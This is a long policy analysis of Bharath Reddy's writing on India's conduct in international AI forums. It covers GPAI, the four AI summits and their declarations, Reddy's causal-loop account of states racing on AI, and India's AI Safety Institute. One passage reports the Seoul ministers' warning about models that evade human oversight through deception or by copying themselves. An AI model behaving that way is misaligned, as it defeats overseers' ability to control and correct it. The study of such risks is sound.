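# Bharath Reddy on India's Stance toward International AI Safety Efforts

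## Bharath Reddy's work and India's record in international AI forums

Bharath Reddy is an Indian technology policy researcher and an Associate Fellow in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme of the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public policy research and teaching in Bengaluru. He writes about how governments handle artificial intelligence. Since 2023, some of his writing has touched on the AI summits, a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026, and on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body to which India belongs. India has taken leading roles in both forums but has passed no general law on AI.

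Reddy worked as an engineer before moving into policy. The Takshashila Institution's staff profile, *Bharath Reddy*, lists 12 years of work on software for 4G LTE base stations, the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to a network. India's World's contributor note, also titled *Bharath Reddy*, places this work at two leading Indian telecom firms. Reddy then took Takshashila's technology policy certificate course, which Reddy now manages, and moved into research on AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications. The engineering background probably shows in Reddy's policy work, which treats AI as a supply chain of data, computing power, models and applications. The work focuses on who controls each part and gives much less space to how a powerful model might misbehave.

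### The writings and who signed them

Reddy has written little about India's conduct in international AI forums. Much of it is co-authored, and a sentence with five authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

The earliest relevant text is the Takshashila Institution's *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a discussion document by Reddy, Pai and three colleagues. Reddy is listed first, but the names are in alphabetical order by given name, so the order doesn't show who led the work. The document came out in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, but discusses neither that meeting nor GPAI. It accepts that ethics and safety are real concerns and observes that governments elsewhere concentrate on them, but looks at AI from the standpoint of India's national interest instead. It is sceptical of talk about human extinction, and a boxed passage faults Silicon Valley figures,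 including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, for "hyping speculative existential threats". It takes no position on international cooperation. A closing list of discussion questions notes that the big developers operate worldwide and asks whether that is a valid case for countries to harmonise their AI governance, but the document doesn't answer.

Three months later, Reddy published a solo essay, *Building the Yard* (Reddy, 2024), in *India in Transition*, a series from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India. Reddy described it as based on the 2023 document. The essay is about India's access to the ingredients of AI. It mentions global efforts to govern the technology only in passing and names no summit, but it helps with attribution. Where it repeats the joint document, as on national interest and strategic autonomy, the view can safely be attributed to Reddy personally.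 The essay omits the passage on existential hype, so it would be a mistake to quote that scepticism, a joint position from 2023, as Reddy's personal view today.

Takshashila's annual survey, *State of AI Governance*, is the fullest source on the forums themselves. The first edition, *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 with six authors. Bharath Reddy is listed first, and this time the order is not alphabetical, which may mean that Reddy led the work. The second edition, *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), followed on 17 February 2026. Its five authors include both Bharath Reddy and Shobhankita Reddy, a research analyst at Takshashila.

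Both editions compare the United States, the European Union, China and India on five criteria, including transparency and the state's capacity to govern, and the authors acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat subjective. Both also describe the main international groupings. They show what the team jointly thought of India's regulation and the forums' importance, but not what Reddy himself contributed. Neither edition assesses the New Delhi summit, although the second appeared while it was under way. The second edition's entry on the AI summits repeats the previous year's almost word for word and still gives the number of meetings as three.

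In *Analysing India's AI Ecosystem*, a 28-minute episode of Takshashila's daily podcast, All Things Policy, Adya Madhavan spoke with "Bharat Reddy" and Anwesha Sen about the New Delhi summit and some of the ideas discussed there. There is little doubt that this is Bharath Reddy, since the podcast is Takshashila's and Madhavan and Sen both worked on the first annual report. The published description attributes no opinion to any of the three, so it does not show whether Reddy approved of the summit.

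The most direct statement of Reddy's own thinking on international AI safety is a short blog post from 31 July 2026. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) uses a cause-and-effect diagram to explain why states that feel threatened race to build AI and avoid binding commitments. Reddy is the post's sole named author and disclosed using the AI model Claude to copy-edit it and brainstorm the diagram. The post mentions New Delhi once, as the latest location in the summit series, but does not discuss India's behaviour, so any application of the argument to India is the reader's inference.

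Reddy has kept publishing since then. Recent work listed on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page includes a paper of 30 September 2026 with Rijesh Panicker on speeding up the spread of AI in India, and one of 13 October with Pranay Kotasthane on chokepoints in AI geopolitics. An article that Reddy alone signed in *The Indian Express* on 25 September is the closest to this report's subject. According to its headline, the US and China "are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems". This claim is about international restraint, but it concerns two other countries, and an editor may have written it. None of the listed titles mentions an AI summit, GPAI or India's AI Safety Institute.

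### GPAI and India's part in it

GPAI is the older forum. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set it up in 2020 with several like-minded countries, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. The 15 founding members, including India, pledged to support responsible and "human-centric" AI and to respect the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, had adopted the year before. Those principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

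GPAI had 44 members by 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025). Its work covers responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Unlike the AI summits, it is a standing organisation with a membership list and a programme of work. It can study problems and make recommendations, but it is not a regulator, and its members are free to ignore its advice.

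India hosted GPAI's annual summit in New Delhi in December 2023, which the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, expected to take up AI governance (ORF, 2023). India held the lead chair in 2024, and GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi again that July. In the same year, GPAI and the OECD formally combined their work on AI. India is not a member of the OECD, so the merged partnership lets it take part in AI work that the OECD would otherwise run without it.

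### The AI summits, from guest to host

The summits, by contrast, are a series of separate events, each with its own host and agenda, that bring heads of state and ministers together with companies such as Meta and DeepMind. Governments attend by invitation and do not become members. The summits typically produce a declaration or a set of voluntary pledges, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

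Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, the record of an event that Carnegie India organised with India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists all four meetings with their hosts and co-chairs. Their official names, in order, are the AI Safety Summit, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. Only the first includes the word "safety", but *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a feature from the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, still called the whole series "Global AI Safety Summits".

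The United Kingdom held the first meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to address the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. India and 28 other jurisdictions participated, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) on what an Indian AI Safety Institute might look like. Other accounts give 28 states because they don't count the European Union. South Korea hosted the second meeting in Seoul in May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-chair. India took part in the ministers' session but did not help run the event.

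In February 2025, India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, hosted by France in Paris. This was India's first formal leadership role in the summit series. The summit was also much larger than earlier ones, with representatives from more than 100 countries. The joint declaration was signed by 58 countries, including India and China.

A year later India hosted the summit in New Delhi, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced after Paris. CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the notice of a talk at the Washington think tank, described the summit's aim as amplifying the perspectives of the Global South, broadly the world's poorer and middle-income countries. India was the first such country to host a summit in the series. The organisers built the programme around three "sutras", or themes: People, Planet and Progress. In the Carnegie Endowment's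 view (2026), the conversation had by then shifted from the existential risks of frontier systems to AI's effects in the real world.

Sources give different lengths for the New Delhi summit, mostly because it was several events at once. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* gave the scheduled dates as 19 and 20 February. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026), a retrospective in an Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine, describes six days from 16 February and more than 500,000 footfalls, or entries through the gate. The number of people was presumably smaller, but the summit was still more like a national fair than like the invitation-only meeting at Bletchley Park.

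In 27 months, India went from one guest among 29 to co-chair and then host. Over the same period, it kept AI regulation light at home, relying on voluntary guidelines and existing law instead of a general AI statute with penalties.

### What does the convening country gain?

India pursued the two policies together from the start. In April 2023, months before the Bletchley Park summit, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. On 15 February 2026, the day before the New Delhi summit opened, the government's Press Information Bureau published *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary of the national guidelines. It listed among its key takeaways that the guidelines put "innovation over restraint".

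The contrast can be exaggerated. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which reports the statement to Parliament, also finds that the government has swung between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one since 2022. India has some binding rules that affect AI, though it has avoided a comprehensive law on AI risk. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) records mandatory labels for synthetic content, alongside a general reliance on self-regulation.

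Money was part of the reason India wanted to convene talks on AI safety. During the summit the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India expected more than $200 billion in AI investment over the next two years, as reported in Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Hosting also gave India a large say in the agenda, which it used to put development and public services near the centre. The three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from technology companies, so a government could chair or host the next one without taking on any obligation that conflicted with its domestic policy.

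If a country gives up nothing by hosting, then hosting is poor evidence that it is committed to safety. A country that will not bind its own developers is also badly placed to ask the United States or China to bind theirs. India might answer that it has no frontier developers to bind, and that its interest lies in getting access to the technology and a voice in the rules. Both the criticism and the reply are inferences from India's conduct. Reddy does not address the question directly in any of the works described above. He came closest in November 2023, when he and four co-authors asked whether harmonising AI governance across countries was worth pursuing at all, a few weeks before India hosted GPAI.

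## Why Reddy thinks international AI safety commitments are weakening

Reddy had earlier asked whether countries should harmonise their AI rules. In a solo blog post from July 2026, Reddy instead asks why the turn from safety to speed has been so hard to reverse, given that civil society, regulators and even some governments want restraint. Reddy answers with a causal loop diagram, which shows how factors in a system raise or lower one another. One of its three loops drives the race to build AI, another erodes international rules, and the third pushes back but takes effect late.

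### Creative insecurity in Taylor and in Reddy

The driving force in the diagram is "creative insecurity", a term from the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). Reddy uses it to describe how military or economic threats from outside force rival groups at home to put aside their quarrels and fund science and technology heavily. Taylor defines a country as creatively insecure when threats from abroad outweigh the dangers of political and economic rivalry at home. People who lose out from new technology try to block it, and they succeed less often when the country faces a greater danger from abroad.

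On Taylor's version, a bitter enough domestic fight over jobs or data centres could weaken a country's drive to innovate in AI even if the foreign threat stayed the same. Reddy's summary mentions only the foreign threat, so it leaves out this way for the race to slow down. Taylor was also trying to explain why some countries are better at science and technology than others. Reddy seems to have extended the idea to explain why international agreements are weak, and that extension needs its own evidence.

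### The three loops

Reddy calls the first loop the Build Race. A government that feels threatened adopts an industrial policy for AI, the policy draws in investment, and the investment raises capability. Rival governments do the same, so everyone's insecurity rises again.

The Sinking Floor describes how insecurity weakens international rules. Insecure states are less willing to accept binding commitments, so any agreements they reach are weaker. Weak agreements make the whole regime lose credibility. States then can't rely on it for assurance about what their rivals are doing, so they remain insecure.

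The usual test for such a diagram is to count the negative links, where more of one thing leads to less of the next. Each negative link reverses the direction of a change. If the number is even, the reversals cancel out and a rise leads to a further rise, so the loop is reinforcing. If it is odd, a rise leads to a fall, so the loop is balancing. The Build Race has no negative links. Reddy's prose implies that the Sinking Floor has two, since insecurity lowers the willingness to be bound and assurance lowers insecurity. Both loops are therefore reinforcing. Relabelling "willingness" as "unwillingness" would move one of the negative links but leave the total at two.

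In the third loop, the Lagging Brake, harm becomes visible, the public demands oversight, and governments respond with regulation that, in Reddy's word, "bites". Presumably the regulation then reduces the harm. This last link is the only negative one, so the loop is balancing.

Reddy doesn't say exactly what the regulation restricts, which matters because rules that make AI products less harmful could fail to slow the Build Race. Slowing it would require limiting investment or capability, and a government that limited its own while a rival carried on would probably feel less secure than before. The post does not discuss that possibility.

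Reddy gives three reasons why regulation is slow to act as a brake. Harms take time to appear. Lobbying grows with investment and weakens the rules. Capable models are also becoming a commodity, which spreads them across thousands of deployers and leaves regulators without an obvious target. The point about lobbying implies another reinforcing loop that Reddy doesn't name: more investment pays for more lobbying, which weakens regulation and so attracts more investment.

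Events since July suggest that the brake can also be triggered in ways the diagram leaves out. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported on 1 October that fears of an existential threat from more powerful AI had fuelled calls for a slowdown. The people making these calls are reacting to harm they expect, so public demand can arise before harm is visible. India's government also now says the country may need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) connects this to India's anxiety to get ahead in AI, which has spread from acquiring the technology to building a legal framework to govern it. If that is right, insecurity can sometimes lead directly to regulation, a link the diagram lacks.

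### The annual reports' verdict on the forums

Reddy's post opens by claiming that every major power chose innovation over safety, citing the second *State of AI Governance* report. The report, from the Takshashila Institution, uses the milder phrase "innovation over accountability". Safety and accountability overlap, but a government can ask companies for very little disclosure and still test models for dangerous abilities.

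The co-authors' joint view of GPAI and the AI summits became more critical over ten months. The Takshashila Institution's first edition, from April 2025, conceded that most such groupings have no binding commitments and lack the backing of all their members, but credited them with raising important concerns and helping to "drive convergence in AI governance efforts". The second edition's summary omits the credit for convergence and says the forums mostly serve as places to share concerns "instead of making real changes". The body of that edition keeps a weaker version of the point, saying that convergence through these platforms could make compliance simpler for multinational companies. It describes more momentum outside intergovernmental bodies, in a US government consortium on AI safety with over 280 members and in the sharing of safety knowledge between companies.

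This verdict has little support on GPAI, since neither edition examines what GPAI's projects have achieved. Reddy's post doesn't mention GPAI, so the judgement on it is the co-authors' joint view.

### Broader declarations, thinner commitments?

The post's main evidence for the Sinking Floor is a single sentence in which Reddy describes the summits from Bletchley to Delhi as a descent towards "broader declarations, thinner commitments". Readers can check this description against the summit texts.

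The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The participants resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop risk-based policies in their own countries. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The wording left countries ample room to opt out, with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and an acknowledgement that national approaches may differ. A smaller group went further on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate statement from ten countries, the EU and a group of AI developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor India was part of it.

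The Seoul summit produced three texts that were more specific than Bletchley's. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them. In the leaders' declaration and its annex, ten countries and the EU backed an international network to advance safety science, as well as AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. A larger group of ministers, including India's, warned of models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and of models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

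The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its signatories agreed on an open and inclusive approach that would make AI "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025). *From Safety to Impact*, a review of the summit process (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026), describes Paris as the point where the agenda widened to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure.

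The New Delhi text is the broadest and requires the least of its participants. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers seven subjects, from energy efficiency to workforce training. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the value of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Seoul ministers planned to take action, while the Delhi participants mostly "take note" of things, such as a charter on spreading access to AI that the declaration calls non-binding.

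Companies made pledges in Delhi too. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, the Indian government drafted these New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments and 13 companies endorsed them. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reported that the pledges concern data on real-world AI use and the testing of models in many languages. Both subjects are useful, particularly for a country with as many languages as India, but they have little to do with the severe risks that the ministers had listed in Seoul.

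| Text | Endorsed by | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
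| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The New Delhi total later rose to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal.

Reddy is right about where the summit series ended up but wrong about how it got there. Commitments became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, but after Seoul the texts specified much less about dangerous models. The commitments had no binding force to lose, because nobody accepted a legally binding obligation at any of the four summits. The Sinking Floor starts from an unwillingness to be bound, which was already present at Bletchley, when the declarations were supposedly at their strongest.

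### Who refused to sign in Paris

Discussing the summits, Reddy writes of "the two most capable states walking away in Paris". In an argument about an AI race, that can only mean the United States and China. But both annual reports record that China signed, and RTHK reported at the time that the US and Britain refused.

The reports are inconsistent about who refused to endorse the Paris statement. In both editions, the executive summary and the overview of international forums name the US and the EU, while the detailed entry on the summits correctly names the US and the UK. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice issued three days before the Paris meeting opened, records that all delegations had voted in favour of endorsing the statement.

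The correction removes the most striking evidence for the Sinking Floor. Only one of the two leading AI powers refused to sign the declaration. The other country that refused was the UK, which had started the summit series. If both leading powers had refused even a vague declaration, that would have been a strong sign that rivalry was breaking down cooperation.

A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. China did not join either of the texts that governments endorsed in Seoul, and the US did not join the one in Paris. Each of the two leading states has stayed out of at least one summit's agreements, though never at the same summit. China's signature in Paris is little evidence that it would accept binding commitments, because the Paris statement was not binding. The general claim that rival powers avoid binding commitments is consistent with all four summits, but they could hardly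 have disproved it, since none offered a binding text.

### Evidence that cooperation has held up

The US endorsed the Delhi declaration alongside China and the UK, a year after refusing to endorse the one in Paris, which complicates the idea that commitments have steadily weakened. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It also notes that Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the US in New Delhi, repeated there that his government "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". Together, the endorsement and Kratsios's statement fit Reddy's account fairly well, because the US returned when the declaration required almost nothing of it. Fortune (2026) likewise judged the week big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

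The same pattern has other explanations, though. A group of around 90 governments will usually agree on less than a group of 11, whether or not they feel threatened. The US also changed government between Seoul and Paris, and according to the Takshashila Institution's second report, the Trump administration gave less weight to multilateral cooperation than its predecessor. That change could explain weaker commitments without a feedback loop. Reddy could reply that insecurity about China helped shape the new policy, but he doesn't try to separate the two causes in the post.

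Some people close to the Delhi summit reject the idea that it left safety behind. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast about the work of Balaraman Ravindran, co-chair of the summit's safety working group, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India said the story that India had moved away from safety and left frontier risks behind was "not right". The declaration offers some support for this view, since it recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Singh's point and Reddy's are compatible, because Reddy's complaint is about commitments, and a working group can do serious safety work even when the governments' joint text promises very little.

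No opinion from the All Things Policy episode is on record, so the passing mention in the July post is the only judgement on Delhi that can safely be credited to Reddy.

A more serious challenge came from outside the summits. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Reddy's diagram, the lack of assurance keeps insecurity high, and a working incident channel is a source of assurance that needs no treaty or summit. The announcement does not contradict the Sinking Floor, however, because neither the dialogue nor the channel is a binding commitment. The headline on Reddy's *Indian Express* article that month suggests continuing doubt that either country will hold back.

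The Partial Test Ban Treaty is also a reason to question the loop's first link. The US and the Soviet Union signed it in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear of a rival can make governments want binding limits, especially after a bad enough scare.

### Two levers and the limits of the diagram

Reddy thinks something similar could happen with AI. Reddy writes that the outcome is "not set in stone" because reinforcing loops can be flipped, and suggests two ways to change it. One is a focusing event, a shock that bypasses the delay in the Lagging Brake. Reddy's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose demonstrated ability to exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously prompted governments to consider overseeing models before release. The other way is to strengthen monitoring capacity so that governments can respond faster.

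As Reddy describes them, both levers act on the brake by shortening the time between a danger and a rule. Reddy introduces them as a way to reverse the reinforcing loops, but they don't do that directly. Monitoring could reverse the Sinking Floor if states used it to check on one another, because better checks would give them more assurance, which would make them less insecure and more willing to commit. Reddy doesn't say in the post who would monitor whom.

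Focusing events could also speed up both the Build Race and the Lagging Brake. A model that breaks into software by itself is an argument for oversight, but a defence ministry also sees it as a capability that a rival may soon have.

The diagram can't show which effect would be larger. It gives the direction of each influence, but not its size or how many months or years it takes, and none of the links is fitted to data. Although there are two reinforcing loops and only one balancing loop, a strong balancing loop can contain two weak reinforcing ones. Even the claim that the floor is sinking goes slightly beyond Reddy's description of the loop, in which insecurity "stays high". That wording would fit a regime stuck at a low level just as well as one that is still getting worse.

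## India's priorities at home and its AI Safety Institute

Reddy's diagram describes states that build powerful AI and fear falling behind. India mostly buys or borrows the technology. In writing on India, from the 2024 essay *Building the Yard* to articles from autumn 2026, Reddy repeatedly worries that a few companies and their home governments control what the country needs.

### Four layers and who controls them

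The essay's title plays on US officials' talk of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight control over a short list of critical technologies that rivals need. Reddy concludes that India must find ways to keep its strategic autonomy, roughly the freedom to pursue its own interests without another country's permission.

In the essay's four layers, data and computation feed the model, and the model supports the applications. Newcomers face barriers at every layer, and a company that controls several layers has an advantage over one that controls a single layer. Google, for example, trains its own models on its own hardware, partly with its own data, and puts them into products that people already use.

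Three American companies held 65 percent of the world's cloud computing market when Reddy wrote, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for AI processors. The cloud companies' market share concerns Reddy because they also sell models and applications, so they could use restrictive contracts or high switching costs to shut out competitors. Reddy treats Nvidia's dominance as a geopolitical risk.

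At the model layer, India is short of top researchers. It has 16 percent of the world's AI workforce, but more than 80 percent of its best AI researchers move abroad. Reddy therefore expected Indian companies to struggle to build world-class models and to do better with applications. The government could help by building open datasets that represent India's population.

Reddy's only concrete proposal for managing AI risk is that developers follow a framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Takshashila Institution's second annual report, NIST is revising that framework to remove references to fairness and bias. The proposal now fits poorly with the concern in Reddy's essay about AI making more errors for minorities, women and the elderly. If India relies on another country's safety standards, that country's government can change them. This is a good argument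 for an Indian testing body, though Reddy did not make it.

### Chips, open models and sovereignty

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The US and 18 allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could not buy at all, and India was in the middle tier, which capped how many chips it could buy. The Trump administration repealed the framework in May, just before it took effect.

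Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* welcomed the repeal. The institution's *Blogs* page credits the piece to Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad. They conceded that India's cap was far above what the country could use, but objected that multinationals might have moved advanced work, and the people who do it, to countries in the top tier. With the framework gone, they thought the Indian government's purchases of processors deserved "reconsideration". However, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker argued in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation* that American controls would probably persist in other forms.

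The post on the repeal ends by calling for "a multilateral consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure" instead of policies that seek unilateral dominance, which is close to a proposal for international governance. This seems to conflict with Reddy's July 2026 post, which treats thin commitments as a symptom of a failing regime. Perhaps Reddy's view changed, or a co-author wrote the sentence. Reddy could also hold both views, because the alternative in 2025 was American control of everyone's chips, and voluntary disclosure is clearly better for India than that.

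In their 2025 post, the four authors also reject controls built into chips, which could report a chip's location or block certain uses, because of the cost, the surveillance and the loss of autonomy. But some AI governance researchers favour such controls because they could help states verify that rivals are keeping an agreement. The four authors therefore reject one of the few technical tools that might provide the assurance states lack in Reddy's later diagram. Their objection is strong if one government runs the controls but weaker if states run them jointly, an option not considered in the post.

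The Takshashila Institution published *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* in March 2026, a few weeks after the New Delhi summit, and lists it among Reddy's blogs, though it may have a co-author. The post argues that India probably cannot build every layer of AI for itself. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91 billion, which means it spent the equivalent of the Mission's five-year budget roughly every five days.

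On this view, it would be good for companies from several countries to compete at the frontier, even if none is Indian. India would concentrate on open-source models and on uses that frontier companies neglect because the customers have little money. In one example, a specialised model trained on local data identifies a crop pest, and a small language model lets the farmer ask about it aloud in her own language. The main obstacle is data, which in many cases nobody has collected yet.

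The government had reached a similar conclusion in January. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual Economic Survey, argues that with limited capital, computing power and energy, India doesn't need to pursue scale for its own sake.

Relying on open models shifts India's dependence toward Chinese labs, which the second annual report predicts will continue to dominate the rankings of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October 2026 *The Indian Express* ran an article by Reddy headlined "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall", according to the Takshashila Institution's list of publications. The headline, which may have been written by an editor, suggests that Beijing could restrict the supply at will. A blog post by Reddy's colleague Arindam Goswami has a more reassuring title, "You cannot embargo a download". Both can be true,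 because if Beijing restricted the supply, India would keep the models it already has but might not get the next ones.

### How the annual reports judge India

The two *State of AI Governance* reports score each country or bloc from 0 to 10 on their five criteria:

- **Transparency and accountability** covers required evaluations, disclosure, licences, penalties and complaint procedures.
- **Promotion of innovation** covers funding, skills, research and openness to new companies.
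- **Geopolitical considerations** covers a state's ability to secure the building blocks of AI and deny them to others.
- **Societal wellbeing** covers protection from harm, as well as environmental costs.
- **State capacity to govern** covers the money, institutions and skilled people available for enforcement.

The authors assign the scores themselves, without a formula, and explain their reasoning in prose, which is more informative than the scores. In the second edition they dropped a similar chart for companies because the companies' approaches varied too much to measure. They kept the chart for countries, although countries vary at least as much. The chart has no separate criterion for safety, so a country could score well without being able to test a dangerous model.

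The Takshashila Institution team called India's regulation light-touch in the first edition. In the second, it added that implementation "relies on voluntary adoption and lacks dedicated enforcement funding". The team made these judgements jointly and presents them more as description than as complaint.

India's "light-touch" approach still includes some binding rules. The Takshashila Institution's second edition describes the medical device regulator's guidelines as part of a voluntary ethical framework, but its appendix lists a 2025 directive from the same regulator that requires licences for medical AI software, validation on Indian patients and monitoring after sale. A diagnostic tool in India may therefore face stricter rules than a general-purpose chatbot that people ask for medical advice.

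The authors also graded their earlier forecasts, and the one most relevant to India's strategy was wrong. In April 2025 they predicted with high confidence that much of the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised computing power would go unused, because too few applicants would qualify and the paperwork would hinder them. By February 2026 the scheme had grown from a planned 18,693 processors to 38,000 and had allocated over ₹1,200 crore (about $145 million) to more than 300 users, mostly to train Indian models.

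Reddy and Panicker plainly accept that their forecast was wrong. Their figures show that people want the subsidy, but not how busy the processors are. The result also weakens the advice in the May 2025 post, which they co-signed a month after making the forecast. That advice was based on the view that Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed. The demand for subsidised computing suggests that price was still a barrier for companies with access to chips.

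The team's doubts have since shifted to adoption. It predicts, again with high confidence, that Indian-language models will keep attracting money but few people will use them. This fits the complaint in the March post that developers struggle to find and use the models India has already funded.

The other India-specific forecast, made with moderate confidence, was that regulators would focus on content deemed harmful to the government or society. The authors marked it correct, citing the new rules on synthetic content. They don't mention the AI Safety Institute in any of their three new forecasts for India, though they expect China to formalise a state-led AI safety framework.

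### From a secretariat to an institute

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. The plan was for a hub-and-spoke body, with a central office coordinating work at universities, research organisations and companies. The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission. That part received ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) in the mission's 2024 budget, about 0.2 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent for computing power.

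The first annual report covers events as recent as the Paris summit in February 2025, but its assessment of India's capacity to govern AI omits the institute. It instead discusses a Technical Secretariat, proposed in the government's draft guidelines, that would have monitored AI harms in real time and connected industry with policymakers. The report calls the secretariat's implementation "uncertain".

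The final India AI Governance Guidelines followed in November 2025. They created an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and gave the institute much of the work intended for the secretariat, along with testing and standards. The committee that drafted them, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at the time.

The second annual report is inconsistent about whether the institute exists. The executive summary refers to "ongoing efforts" to establish it, a later page lists its "establishment" as progress made in 2025, and the next page says the guidelines "propose" it. All three could be loosely true if ministers have announced the institute but not finished building it. Whether it exists still matters, because the report counts institutions towards a country's capacity to govern.

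On 1 October 2026, 20 months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one. The headline alone doesn't show how much progress India had made, but it suggests that the announcement had not settled the matter.

### A voice, or other people's priorities?

The same article gives the main argument for an institute, which is that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". Another opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), says India should shape AI safety in a way that benefits Indians and sets an example for other emerging economies.

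Hosting the New Delhi summit does not seem to have given India enough of a say in AI safety rules. In October, eight months after the summit, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, was still calling for wider consultation on them. An institute would give India people who can take part in technical discussions between summits. India had not yet announced its institute when the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, and it was not among the network's ten founding members. Kenya was, so developing countries were not excluded.

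The opposing worry is that an institute modelled on the British or American ones would adopt their priorities as well as their methods. Its staff might spend their time on catastrophic risks from frontier models while Indians face deepfake fraud or AI that performs poorly in their own languages. Reddy and his co-authors expressed scepticism about existential risk in their joint 2023 document, which gives some idea of how they may have viewed such an institute, but this is only an inference. Reddy takes no position on the institute in the solo pieces discussed here.

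Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard. Without them, an Indian institute would have to rely largely on tests designed elsewhere, and a model could pass those tests but still fail badly in Marathi or Tamil.

The two sets of priorities also overlap more than the debate implies. A model that helps someone attack a power grid is as dangerous in India as in Britain. India's strategy is another reason to test for such abilities. When an organisation runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw the model, so the country using it has more responsibility for checking it.

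### Could the institute do the monitoring?

Reddy's July 2026 post calls for stronger monitoring so that governments can respond to AI dangers faster. Reddy does not connect this to India's institute, but monitoring is one of the tasks the guidelines give it.

The institute could probably do useful work on AI systems that are already deployed. It could collect reports of harm, test the models that ministries plan to buy, and examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. Evaluating a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a small share of the 38,000 subsidised processors would support a lot of testing. Multilingual testing is an obvious place to start, because the companies that made pledges in New Delhi agreed to work on it.

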